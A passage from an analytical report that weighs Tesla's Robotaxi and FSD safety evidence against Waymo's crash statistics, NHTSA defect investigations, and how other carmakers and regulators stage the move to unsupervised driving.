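Tesla's single injury crash in 2 million miles is also hard to judge, because whether it looks good or merely ordinary depends on which benchmark is right. At IIHS's rate, drivers in Austin would average 2.8 injury crashes over that distance and have a 22% chance of at most one. Waymo's benchmark for the city is higher because it includes an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. At that rate, drivers would average 6.5 and have only a 1% chance of at most one.

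Tesla published its first Robotaxi safety report on 22 October. According to an automatically generated summary, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), the fleet drove 4.99 million km (3.1 million miles) without an injury or an airbag deployment, while human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four crashes with airbag deployments over the same distance. If the estimate of four is right, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would have about a 2% chance of no airbag deployments. At the rate for manually driven Teslas off highways, the expected number of airbag crashes is 2.3, and the chance of none is 10%.

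The report also covers California, where Tesla must have a person in the driver's seat, so some of the miles are probably supervised. The claim of no injuries also seems inconsistent with the crash in Dallas, unless Tesla excludes injuries that only the passenger reported.

On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) reports that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. It probably did, because Tesla's total would otherwise have had to rise from 3.1 million to 10 million miles in 45 days, or about 1.1 million miles a week. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in late October Waymo was still driving seven times as far as Tesla each week. At Waymo's average for the first half of the year, about 3.9 million miles a week, that would put Tesla at only about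 550,000. People driving Teslas by hand would have about 7.5 major collisions over 10 million miles, so a record with none would be strong evidence of safety if all those miles were driverless.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo publishes its mileage by city and identifies each crash in NHTSA's files, so outsiders can repeat its calculations. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and weights the human rates by where its cars drive. It counts crashes regardless of fault, and injuries to anyone involved. Peer-reviewed journals have published the method.

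| Crashes per million miles, through June 2026 | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag fired in the Waymo (or benchmark) vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers.

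The third row comes closest to Tesla's definition of a major collision. Off highways, customers supervising FSD had 0.34 major collisions per million miles in 2025, nearly seven times the rate for Waymo's unsupervised cars. The comparison is rough because Tesla's customers drive on faster roads and in snow.

Waymo's cars improve most on human drivers at intersections, where they had 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404. The improvement was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 instead of an expected 169, partly because a car can do little about the driver behind it. Jang's data from all driverless operators fit this pattern. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front, while for human drivers the two are equally common.

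#### An independent check

The strongest support for Waymo's figures comes from an IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues. They read the narratives of crashes from 2021 to 2024, judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, and discarded 78% of the crashes as too minor. Across 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers (95% interval: 60 to 75%) and 81% fewer injury crashes.

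Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where its cars had driven little. The three crashes with cyclists were too few to show whether Waymo's rate for such crashes was higher or lower.

The size of Waymo's advantage also depends on the benchmark. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while IIHS found 1.27 in the wider urban area. Adjusting for unreported crashes explains only a small part of that gap, so most of it must come from where and how each study counted crashes. But Waymo's overall injury crash rate of 0.67 is still 55% lower than IIHS's unadjusted human rate of 1.49. That comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because its rate includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported to the police.

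#### Insurance claims

Liability claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that the reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with newer cars, a benchmark that Tesla avoids in its public statements.

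#### What critics say

The Verge Today reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objects that many of Waymo's cars are empty when they crash. An empty car has nobody inside to injure. Jang finds that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car, and that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often serious crashes injure someone. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer for the number of crashes, but empty cars still lower the injury figures.

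The group also points out that Waymo has driven a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year. This objection is weaker, because the total distance Americans drive doesn't affect whether Waymo's record is due to luck. Waymo had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and that difference is too large to be luck.

Other analysts stress that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, according to Quartz (2026). This limits where the results apply but doesn't invalidate them for the roads Waymo uses.

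A more serious limitation is that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo's record therefore can't show directly that its cars meet the UN's standard of a competent and careful driver.

### How many miles each result took

Waymo and its partners could measure common outcomes long before rare ones:

| Outcome | Miles at publication | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Property-damage claims | 3.8 million | 76% fewer |
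| Police-reported crashes | 7.1 million | 55% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | 7.1 million | 80% fewer |
| Intersection crashes with injuries | 56.7 million | 96% fewer |
| Crashes with injured pedestrians | 56.7 million | 92% fewer |
| Serious injuries | 56.7 million | fewer (95% by 271 million) |
| Deaths | more than 271 million | none published |

The results at 56.7 million miles come from a paper that Waymo summarises on its blog. At today's benchmark, human drivers would have had about 1.5 crashes with serious injuries over 7.1 million miles. The same number of major collisions would be expected in Tesla's first 2 million driverless miles, so Tesla's record now provides about as much evidence on major collisions as Waymo's did on serious injuries at 7.1 million miles.

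Waymo says it has not driven far enough to measure its rate of fatal crashes. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and at that rate they would be in about six over the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo's true rate were 80% lower, it would need about 285 million miles to have a good chance of showing an improvement, and it has probably passed that by now. If the rate were only 50% lower, Waymo would need about 900 million miles.

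Until then, Waymo relies partly on simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

### From a managed fleet to an owner's car

Tesla argues that its Robotaxi record applies to customers' cars because both use the same software and hardware. The Next Web agrees that Robotaxis and customers' cars share a codebase, but points out that about half of the roughly 8 million customers' cars have Hardware 3, which can't drive unsupervised. Motorhead describes the Robotaxi software as a modified version of FSD. The Robotaxi fleet also includes Cybercabs, which have no mirrors, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

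Tesla's argument works well for a Model Y with the same computer and software on the same streets. If a Robotaxi misreads a junction in Austin, an owner's car would probably misread it too. It would probably also share faults such as speeding in school zones, which a petition to NHTSA accuses Robotaxis of (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)).

Waymo's results also suggest that good driving can carry over to new cities. Its injury crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. But Waymo chose those cities and prepared for each one, and Teoh and colleagues warn that its results may not apply to future locations or other companies.

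An owner's car would drive on many roads that robotaxis avoid. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's happened on roads with speed limits above 45 mph.

Suppose Tesla's software has 0.2 major collisions per million miles inside a Robotaxi zone and 1.0 outside it. An owner who does 30% of their driving inside the zone would have an overall rate of 0.76, about the same as the rate for driving by hand off highways. The Robotaxi record would show only the 0.2. Restricting owners' cars to the zones would remove this discrepancy, but it would also rule out most of the trips people want to make.

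A private car would also usually have somebody inside. In Jang's sample of the more serious driverless crashes, 44% of crashes with occupied cars injured someone, compared with 28% of all crashes. If the same ratio applied to Waymo's injury crashes, having every car occupied would raise its rate from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles. That would still be 72% below its human benchmark.

Owners would find it harder to do the work of a fleet's support staff. In 791 of the 2,450 crashes in Jang's full data, a tow truck took away only the automated car, often because it couldn't resume driving rather than because of severe damage. Waymo's cars can also send a request for advice to a remote human operator in confusing situations. NHTSA's files include remote help only if it leads to a reportable crash, so they omit cases where the help worked.

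Outsiders can't judge how an owner's car would manage alone without knowing how often Robotaxis need remote support. If they need it once every 1,000 miles, a car without it that drives 13,000 miles a year would get stuck about 13 times a year.

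## What crash and defect investigations have found

A crash rate is an average over millions of miles, but investigators start from particular crashes and near misses and try to establish what the car detected, what it did and what warning it gave. NHTSA has two defect cases about how FSD (Supervised) drives, and both concern mistakes that an unsupervised car would have to handle without a driver's help.

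### How a complaint becomes a recall

When NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation sees a pattern in owners' complaints, journalists' videos, or the crash reports carmakers file under the Standing General Order, it opens a *preliminary evaluation* to find out how common and how serious the problem is. It then either closes the case or upgrades it to an *engineering analysis*, in which it examines the design more closely. NHTSA must do this analysis before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). The maker can recall its cars voluntarily at any point. If it refuses, NHTSA can order a recall, and the maker can fight the order in court.

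In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), part of a preliminary evaluation, NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven with FSD on and off. For each crash, it requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation, covering what the software perceived and planned and what the driver did with the wheel and pedals. It also asked whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

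In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), part of an engineering analysis, NHTSA asked Tesla how often its poor-visibility detector is right, how often it misses and how often it gives a false alarm. The agency also requested the detector's training data, the distances at which the system recognises objects in fog, smoke and glare, and any studies behind its warnings. Incomplete answers could cost Tesla up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA could use the information to calculate rates that outsiders can't, although Tesla may ask it to keep the answers confidential.

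Some inquiries don't allege a defect. In September 2026 NHTSA opened an audit query into the technical data behind Tesla's certification of the Cybercab and whether that certification relied on treating some safety standards as inapplicable.

### The 2023 recall

In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with what it then called FSD Beta. NHTSA had raised concerns about four behaviours: going straight on from a turn-only lane, passing a stop sign without stopping fully, entering a junction on a late amber light without due caution, and responding too little to changes in the speed limit. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but filed the recall. It issued an over-the-air software update that changed how the cars handled those four situations, though owners still had to supervise. That December, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers.

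At least one of the four behaviours was later reported again. In October 2025, NHTSA listed 11 reports in which cars with FSD went straight from turn-only lanes or turned from lanes marked for going straight. Tesla had by then rebuilt the software around an end-to-end network, so the earlier fix may not have carried over.

### Glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened its reduced-visibility case in October 2024 after four crashes. The case initially covered 2.4 million cars. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars, having by then identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

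NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either didn't detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare, or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each of these, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

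A very late warning is almost useless. At 105 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 105 metres to stop, so the warning has to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle.

Tesla started work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. In 2024 Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA has asked why.

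NHTSA has also asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone. The title is suggestive but proves little without the contents. Musk has publicly written that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. His reply is one of 15 public statements that NHTSA asked Tesla to check against the system's real capabilities.

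FSD was in use in these crashes, and warnings came late or not at all. NHTSA hasn't decided whether this amounts to a safety defect, and nobody has published how often it happens. Tesla told the agency that gaps in Tesla's own data prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, so there may be more than nine. Newer software may do better. In April 2025 Tesla said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the cameras' problem with glare, and NHTSA has asked which cars have it.

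Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents, and no recall has followed so far.

The alleged defect in supervised cars is a failure to warn the driver when the cameras are impaired. Without a supervising driver, the same detector would have to trigger a safe stop while the impaired cameras still work well enough for the car to complete it.

### Red lights and oncoming lanes

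The traffic-violations case, which NHTSA opened in October 2025, relies much more on what owners reported:

| | Reduced visibility, March 2026 | Traffic violations, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars covered | 3.20 million | 2.88 million |
| Incidents | 9 | 58 |
| Incidents from owners' complaints | 0 | 44 |
| Crashes | 9 | 14 |
| People injured | 1 | 23 |
| Deaths | 1 | 0 |

The firmest evidence is a set of six crashes that Tesla reported. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), each car had FSD engaged, entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of the crashes caused injuries. In addition, 18 complaints allege similar failures at red lights, and 18 allege that cars entered oncoming lanes or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. Some complaints allege both.

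Even Tesla's reports don't establish why the cars moved. A driver might have pressed the accelerator, for example, which is one reason the pedal data matter.

Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault. Such a fault may barely change a national average. The United States has roughly 300,000 junctions with traffic lights. If they all had equal traffic and FSD ran one in ten red lights at a single junction, that junction would add one failure per three million red-light encounters to the national average. But someone who reached a red light there twice every working day would experience the failure about once a week.

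NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem in Joppa. A safety case would have to explain how, because if engineers only corrected the map for that junction, the problem may still occur at others with the same layout.

At least some cars seem to have stopped at the red light and then driven off. A car accelerating at 2 metres per second squared covers 9 metres in three seconds, so it could be in front of cross traffic before a driver who had relaxed at the light reacts. NHTSA is therefore focusing on whether FSD's unexpected moves "forestall the driver's supervision". If they do, some of these crashes also show how the software would behave without a supervisor.

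By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports. Tesla got an extension to 23 February 2026 for some of its answers because it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, according to correspondence published by NHTSA (2026). In April, Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that NHTSA and Tesla had since held a series of meetings. NHTSA has not announced an upgrade to an engineering analysis since then, so the case appears to remain a preliminary evaluation.

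### Fatal crashes with the system "engaged"

Tesla's reports to NHTSA also include fatal crashes beyond these two cases. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model 3 that killed an 82-year-old in Buena Vista, New Jersey. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla that crossed the median of Route 55, also in New Jersey, and killed a man. Hill and Parkinson identified three more deaths in the November filings they examined.

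According to Tesla's own data, driver assistance was engaged in these crashes. The public versions of the data don't show whether the system was FSD or the much simpler Autopilot, or what the driver was doing, so they are weak evidence about FSD.

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, hit a house at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that he had been using Tesla's self-driving technology. NHTSA opened a special crash investigation three days later, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). The agency has opened 46 such investigations into Teslas with driver assistance over the past decade.

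In July, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which determines the causes of crashes but can't order recalls, published preliminary findings based on the car's data. According to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. Tesla's Elluswamy had already given the same account, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). In *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (2026), Condon takes the finding to suggest that the software was not to blame.

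The driver's reason for pressing the pedal is less clear. Court documents quoted in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) allege that he didn't brake and that the car had no mechanical fault. He told investigators that he had passed out. The manslaughter charge is still an allegation, and the NTSB has not yet determined the crash's probable cause.

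Whatever its cause, the crash shows a hazard that a private unsupervised car would have and a Cybercab would not. An owner who falls asleep or loses consciousness could press the accelerator by accident. The maker would have to decide when the car should ignore the pedal, and show that the car still responds when someone presses it deliberately to escape danger. Pedal mistakes are a familiar explanation for runaway cars. AutoSpies' *Feds Slam The Door On Tesla Sudden Acceleration Claims* (2026) reported on 5 December that NHTSA had rejected claims of sudden acceleration in 2.2 million Teslas and blamed drivers for hitting the wrong pedal.

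### Robotaxis in school zones

Only one of these complaints is about driverless cars. It comes from a petition, which NHTSA received on 23 September 2026, alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones with the automated system engaged. On 9 October NHTSA opened a review to decide whether to grant the petition, which would start an investigation, or deny it. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) describes this more accurately than Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026), which calls the review a probe.

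The evidence so far consists of the complaint and three videos, and NHTSA lists no crashes. The review covers about 1,000 cars. Tesla could largely establish whether the allegation is true by comparing its cars' recorded speeds with the location and hours of each school zone. If it is true, the behaviour would resemble the problem with changing speed limits in the 2023 recall, except that these cars have no driver to slow them down.

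### What Tesla's data labellers described

In May 2026, former data labellers, who marked up video from customers' cars to train the software, described driving failures to Reuters, and one said they wouldn't ride in a Robotaxi even if paid. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey summarised their accounts of a Tesla crashing into a concrete wall, cars failing to avoid a construction zone or pull over for emergency vehicles, near misses with children, and cars passing a school bus with its stop arm out.

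The labellers saw footage that outsiders can't, and several raised concerns. But they may see far more failures than a typical customer does, because a company has good reason to send them clips in which something went wrong. Somebody who watched 100 such clips a day would distrust even very good software. The letter also gives no dates, software versions or mileage for the incidents. The labellers' testimony is most useful as a list of situations to test. For example, an assessor could ask Tesla for every recorded encounter with a stopped school bus and count how often the car failed to stop.

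### What happens when complaints fall

These cases don't establish a crash rate, because people mostly report incidents that frighten them and investigators concentrate on those that cause serious harm. NHTSA's 46 special investigations cover a decade, while Tesla counted 382 major collisions with FSD in ten months of 2025.

Complaints miss even more. At the volunteer tracker's rate, Tesla's customers would have had about 15,000 critical disengagements a day in April 2026. If only one in 100 corrected a traffic violation, drivers were correcting 150 violations a day, more than twice the total number of complaints NHTSA had received by December 2025. Publicity also affects the count, so the rise from 44 to 62 complaints in the two months after NHTSA announced the traffic-violations case doesn't mean the software got worse.

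Complaints can still help show that a problem has faded. In February 2022 NHTSA opened a case about Teslas that braked unexpectedly while using driver assistance, with 354 complaints about Model 3 and Model Y cars. It closed the case in July 2026, after complaints fell. That fall is reasonable evidence because drivers notice when their car brakes for no reason. A fall would be much weaker evidence in the reduced-visibility case, where a driver who gets no warning may not know anything is wrong until the crash.

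Fixing one of these problems can make the other worse. Software that requires stronger evidence before it slows down will brake for fewer shadows but may react later to a real lorry in glare. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla which updates had reduced false braking in poor visibility and whether they had increased missed detections. An update that did both could look like an improvement if judged by complaints alone. Complaints would be even less reliable for unsupervised cars, because owners who aren't watching the road will miss many of the mistakes they now report.

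## Staged release: how makers move from supervised to unsupervised driving

Crash rates, complaints and defect investigations come from cars on the road, so no maker can finish a safety case before it releases anything. A sensible maker therefore treats each release as a trial, letting a limited number of cars drive in limited conditions and using the results to decide what to do next. Drug companies give a new medicine to a few dozen people before giving it to thousands, and they write down in advance which results would end the trial. Tesla has also started with small groups, but it hasn't published which results would make it stop.

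### Two routes

Tesla released its system for use on most kinds of road under human supervision, which it plans to remove later. Mercedes-Benz instead let drivers look away from the road from the start, but only in dense motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. Its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, went on sale in Germany in May 2022, and Mercedes later raised the system's maximum speed to 95 km/h.

Tesla's approach produces far more miles of driving than a Level 3 release would. If 10,000 owners of a Level 3 car each used the system in traffic jams for 5 miles a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 12.5 million miles a year. Tesla's customers were covering that distance in about ten hours in April 2026. Tesla's cars also encounter roundabouts, school buses and roadworks that a motorway system never will. But the Level 3 miles would provide direct evidence about unsupervised driving, including how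 people respond when the car asks them to take over.

The routes also put different people at risk. On Tesla's route, software that still makes mistakes drives past pedestrians and cyclists who never agreed to take part and who rely on the customer to watch the road. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The 43 videos don't show how often drivers fall asleep, but if FSD was driving, nobody was supervising those cars.

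Mercedes removed the supervisor straight away and limited the harm a crash could do by restricting the system to low speeds on motorways. A car at 60 km/h has a quarter of the energy it would have at 120 km/h, and motorways have almost no pedestrians. This protection weakens each time the maker allows higher speeds or more kinds of road. At 95 km/h the car has 2.5 times as much energy as at 60 km/h, so Mercedes needed new evidence for the higher limit. Tesla has to make one much larger change, because removing its supervisor removes a safeguard against every kind of mistake on every kind of road.

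### Tesla's steps since 2020

| Step | Date | Known published criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A small group of chosen owners tests FSD on city streets | October 2020 | None |
| Owners with high driver scores join | Autumn 2021 | A score for the owner's driving |
| Any buyer in North America can use it | November 2022 | None |
| An end-to-end network takes over city driving | Early 2024 | None |
| Robotaxis open in Austin with monitors on board | June 2025 | None |
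| Tesla starts removing the monitors | January 2026 | None |
| Robotaxis run without monitors in six metropolitan areas | By October 2026 | None |
| Owners' cars join the Robotaxi fleet | Planned for the second quarter of 2027 | None so far |

The only numerical requirement for access in this history applied to the human supervisor. Tesla's Safety Score penalised owners for hard braking, hard cornering, following too closely, triggering collision warnings and ignoring Autopilot's warnings until it shut off. The first owners admitted by score had a perfect 100, and by September 2022 a score of 80 was enough. Choosing careful drivers was reasonable for a supervised product, but Tesla lowered the required score without saying how the software's performance justified admitting less careful ones.

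The end-to-end network was the largest change to the software, replacing more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code by Tesla's count. A drug company that changed its molecule would go back to a small trial. Tesla first tried the new version on employees and some customers, but within weeks of the wider release it offered American owners a free month of FSD. The number of people using the software therefore rose just after the track record of earlier versions had become least relevant.

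Tesla began sending version 15 of its driving software to North American customers on 21 November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), and says it handles key safety scenarios 25 times better than the previous version. That would be a large improvement if it means one failure where there used to be 25. Outsiders would need the list of scenarios and the number of failures in each to judge the claim.

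Tesla has been more cautious with its Robotaxis. It began with a few Model Ys carrying invited passengers in a small part of Austin. In October 2026 most of its zones still covered only small parts of their cities, and Lambert reported that the cars kept to low-speed routes, largely stayed off highways and avoided the areas that were harder to drive in. The Miami zone covered mostly West Miami and a strip to its north-west.

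Tesla's robotaxi service opened on 2 November in Fort Worth, which shares a metropolitan area with Dallas. It was the first new city in about three months, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). San Antonio brought the total to eight cities by 19 November. Kothari, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, explains that Tesla has concentrated on Texas and Florida because those states have fewer regulatory obstacles. The order of the cities therefore reflects state law at least as much as safety evidence, and the rollout has left out places with long, snowy winters.

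### Promised and actual dates

| Promise, and when Tesla or Musk made it | Promised for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A drive across the United States with no human input (2016) | End of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| A million robotaxis (2019) | 2020 | The first service opened in June 2025 |
| Driverless rides in Austin (January 2025) | June 2025 | Rides began that month with monitors on board |
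| Owners sleeping in their own cars in many US cities (April 2025) | End of 2025 | The target is now the second quarter of 2027, inside Robotaxi zones |
| Robotaxis for half the US population (July 2025) | End of 2025 | Eight cities by November 2026, plus a supervised service in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| No monitors in Austin (October 2025) | End of 2025 | Tesla began removing them on 22 January 2026 |
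| FSD approval in Europe and China (January 2026) | February 2026 | The Netherlands approved it in April, and a Chinese rollout began in December |

Tesla comes closest to meeting its promised dates when they concern one city or one regulator. Musk gave 20 March as the date for Dutch approval, qualifying it as "what I was told", according to EVXL's *RDW Confirms Tesla FSD (Supervised) Is in Its Final Review Stage* (2026). Tesla then moved the date to 10 April, and the approval came that day. In the week it announced the new date, Tesla also said it expected possible EU-wide approval in the summer (Sterling, 2026). As of December, it is still waiting for that approval.

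A missed date isn't evidence that the car is unsafe, since a safety case requires a company to hold back software that fails a test. Musk has said that caution about unfamiliar places is one reason for going slowly. But when Tesla delays something, outsiders can't tell whether the software failed a safety test, a regulator was slow or the original date was never realistic. Tesla passed the only public threshold, Musk's 10 billion miles, in the spring, and customers still have to supervise.

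### What a gate with a stopping rule would look like

Suppose Tesla decided to let owners' cars drive unsupervised only if its Robotaxis had at most half as many major collisions per mile as Teslas driven by hand off highways, which have about 0.75 per million miles. It could wait until the Robotaxis had driven a fixed 27 million miles and then count their collisions. A better method, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, is to compare the count with two limits as the miles accumulate. Tesla would expand the release if the count fell below the lower limit and stop it if the count rose above the upper one.

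Tesla would first choose how often it is willing to be wrong. Say a fleet no better than manual driving should have about a 5% chance of passing, and a fleet twice as good should have about an 80% chance. If *m* is the number of driverless miles in millions and *k* is the number of major collisions, the limits are

expand when *m* ≥ 7.4 + 1.85*k*

stop when *k* ≥ 2.25 + 0.54*m*

and in between, the fleet carries on at its present size.

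| Major collisions | Expand at | Stop if they all happen within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4 million miles | no limit |
| 1 | 9.2 million | no limit |
| 3 | 12.9 million | 1.4 million miles |
| 5 | 16.6 million | 5.1 million |
| 8 | 22.2 million | 10.6 million |

On average, the test would take about 17 million miles to reach a decision on a fleet twice as safe as manual driving, and about 9 million on a fleet that was no safer. Tesla's first Robotaxi safety report covered 3.1 million miles with no airbag deployments. That result would fall between the limits, so the company would keep driving without adding cars. Tesla would pass if all of the 10 million miles it announced in December were driverless and free of major collisions.

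Tesla would have to publish the formula before seeing the results, because a company that picks its limit afterwards can always choose one it passes. It would also have to state which software versions count towards the total. Pedestrians would need a separate rule, since hitting one may not set off an airbag. That rule could require Tesla to pause the whole fleet after one pedestrian collision that a careful driver would have avoided, until engineers find the cause.

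Makers also need to limit the number of cars. At a rough estimate of 550,000 miles a week, Tesla's fleet would take about 13 weeks to drive 7.4 million miles. If 50,000 owners joined at once and each car drove 30 miles a day, they would do so in five days. If an update then introduced a fault that caused ten major collisions per million miles, there would be 15 a day until somebody noticed. With 1,000 cars each driving 30 miles a day, there would be about one every three days. Adding owners' cars in batches would delay Tesla's rollout by a few months but avoid most of that harm.

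Tesla's plan to restrict owners' cars to its managed fleet is sensible, because Tesla would still choose the streets and run the operation.

The Cybercab is a harder case because its owner can't drive it if it gets stuck. Musk said on 3 December that Tesla would sell "a few" that month, but the software that lets owners recover a stuck car isn't finished, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Selling cars that can't yet be used puts nobody at risk, but enabling them before that software works would leave owners dependent on Tesla's remote staff. Finishing the software would therefore be an obvious condition for enabling the cars.

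### Other makers have become more cautious

| Maker | Unsupervised system or plan | Reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes | Motorways at up to 95 km/h in Germany, and up to 40 mph on some roads in California and Nevada | Left it out of the renewed S-Class in January 2026 |
| BMW | Motorway jams at up to 60 km/h in Germany | Planned to drop it from the 7 Series update in 2026 |
| General Motors | Eyes-off driving, starting on highways | Announced in October 2025 for 2028 |
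| Rivian | Eyes-off driving, later Level 4 | Announced in December 2025, with lidar on its R2 from late 2026 |
| XPeng | Robotaxis, and a private version with the same hardware | Announced in November 2025, with robotaxi trials due in 2026 |
| Changan and Arcfox | Level 3 on named roads in Chongqing and Beijing | Received China's first permits in December 2025 |

Mercedes and BMW had the clearest permission to let private drivers look away, but both backed off, reportedly because of weak demand and high cost, not crashes. A system that works only in slow motorway traffic needs backup brakes and steering and extra sensors, and many drivers will not pay thousands of euros for it. Mercedes has moved towards Tesla's original approach by putting more effort into a Level 2 system that drives in cities while the driver watches. Tesla plans to start unsupervised driving for owners in small, low-speed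 zones, which is closer to how Mercedes began.

GM ended its funding of Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024 and moved the technology into its consumer programme. It already sells Super Cruise, a hands-free system for mapped roads that still requires drivers to watch the road. Rivian is also expanding hands-free driving before it offers eyes-off driving. GM and Rivian, like Tesla, have no record of unsupervised driving in customers' cars, so their target dates deserve the same scepticism.

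China's permits come closest to a formal trial. The industry ministry approved one model from Changan, at up to 50 km/h in traffic jams, and one from Arcfox, a brand of the state-owned carmaker BAIC, at up to 80 km/h. The permits covered only specified roads and operating companies, not private buyers. Officials can therefore learn less about ordinary owners, but they know exactly which cars to stop if something goes wrong.

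Tesla's release in China is different because Tesla sells the software as driver assistance and the driver has to supervise. Tesla began sending it to some cars there on 4 December, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

### Who can stop a release in the United States

A new car does not need federal approval before it goes on sale in the United States. The maker certifies that it meets federal safety standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, and NHTSA checks afterwards. Defect investigations are therefore the main federal means of stopping a release, and they start only after something has gone wrong.

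States decide whether a car may drive without a person responsible for it. Florida requires no special permit for this. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires state authorisation for commercial driverless service, but the company itself attests that its cars can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition.

California is stricter, requiring one permit to test with a driver, another to test without one, and a third to offer the technology to the public. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs permission from the state's utilities commission. Tesla has only the first of the three permits, so a human driver supervises FSD in its Bay Area cars, which legally makes the ride much like any other trip with a chauffeur.

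Kothari attributes those drivers to California's rules, while Lambert says Tesla doesn't want to give the state the data required for anything above Level 2. The rules alone don't fully explain the drivers, because Waymo carries passengers in California without them, and in 2023 Mercedes got a permit to offer Drive Pilot to private buyers there. Lambert is inferring Tesla's motive, but Tesla could disprove the inference by applying for a permit.

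A state that requires permits can also suspend them. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, about three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide within days.

### Europe's approval of the supervised system

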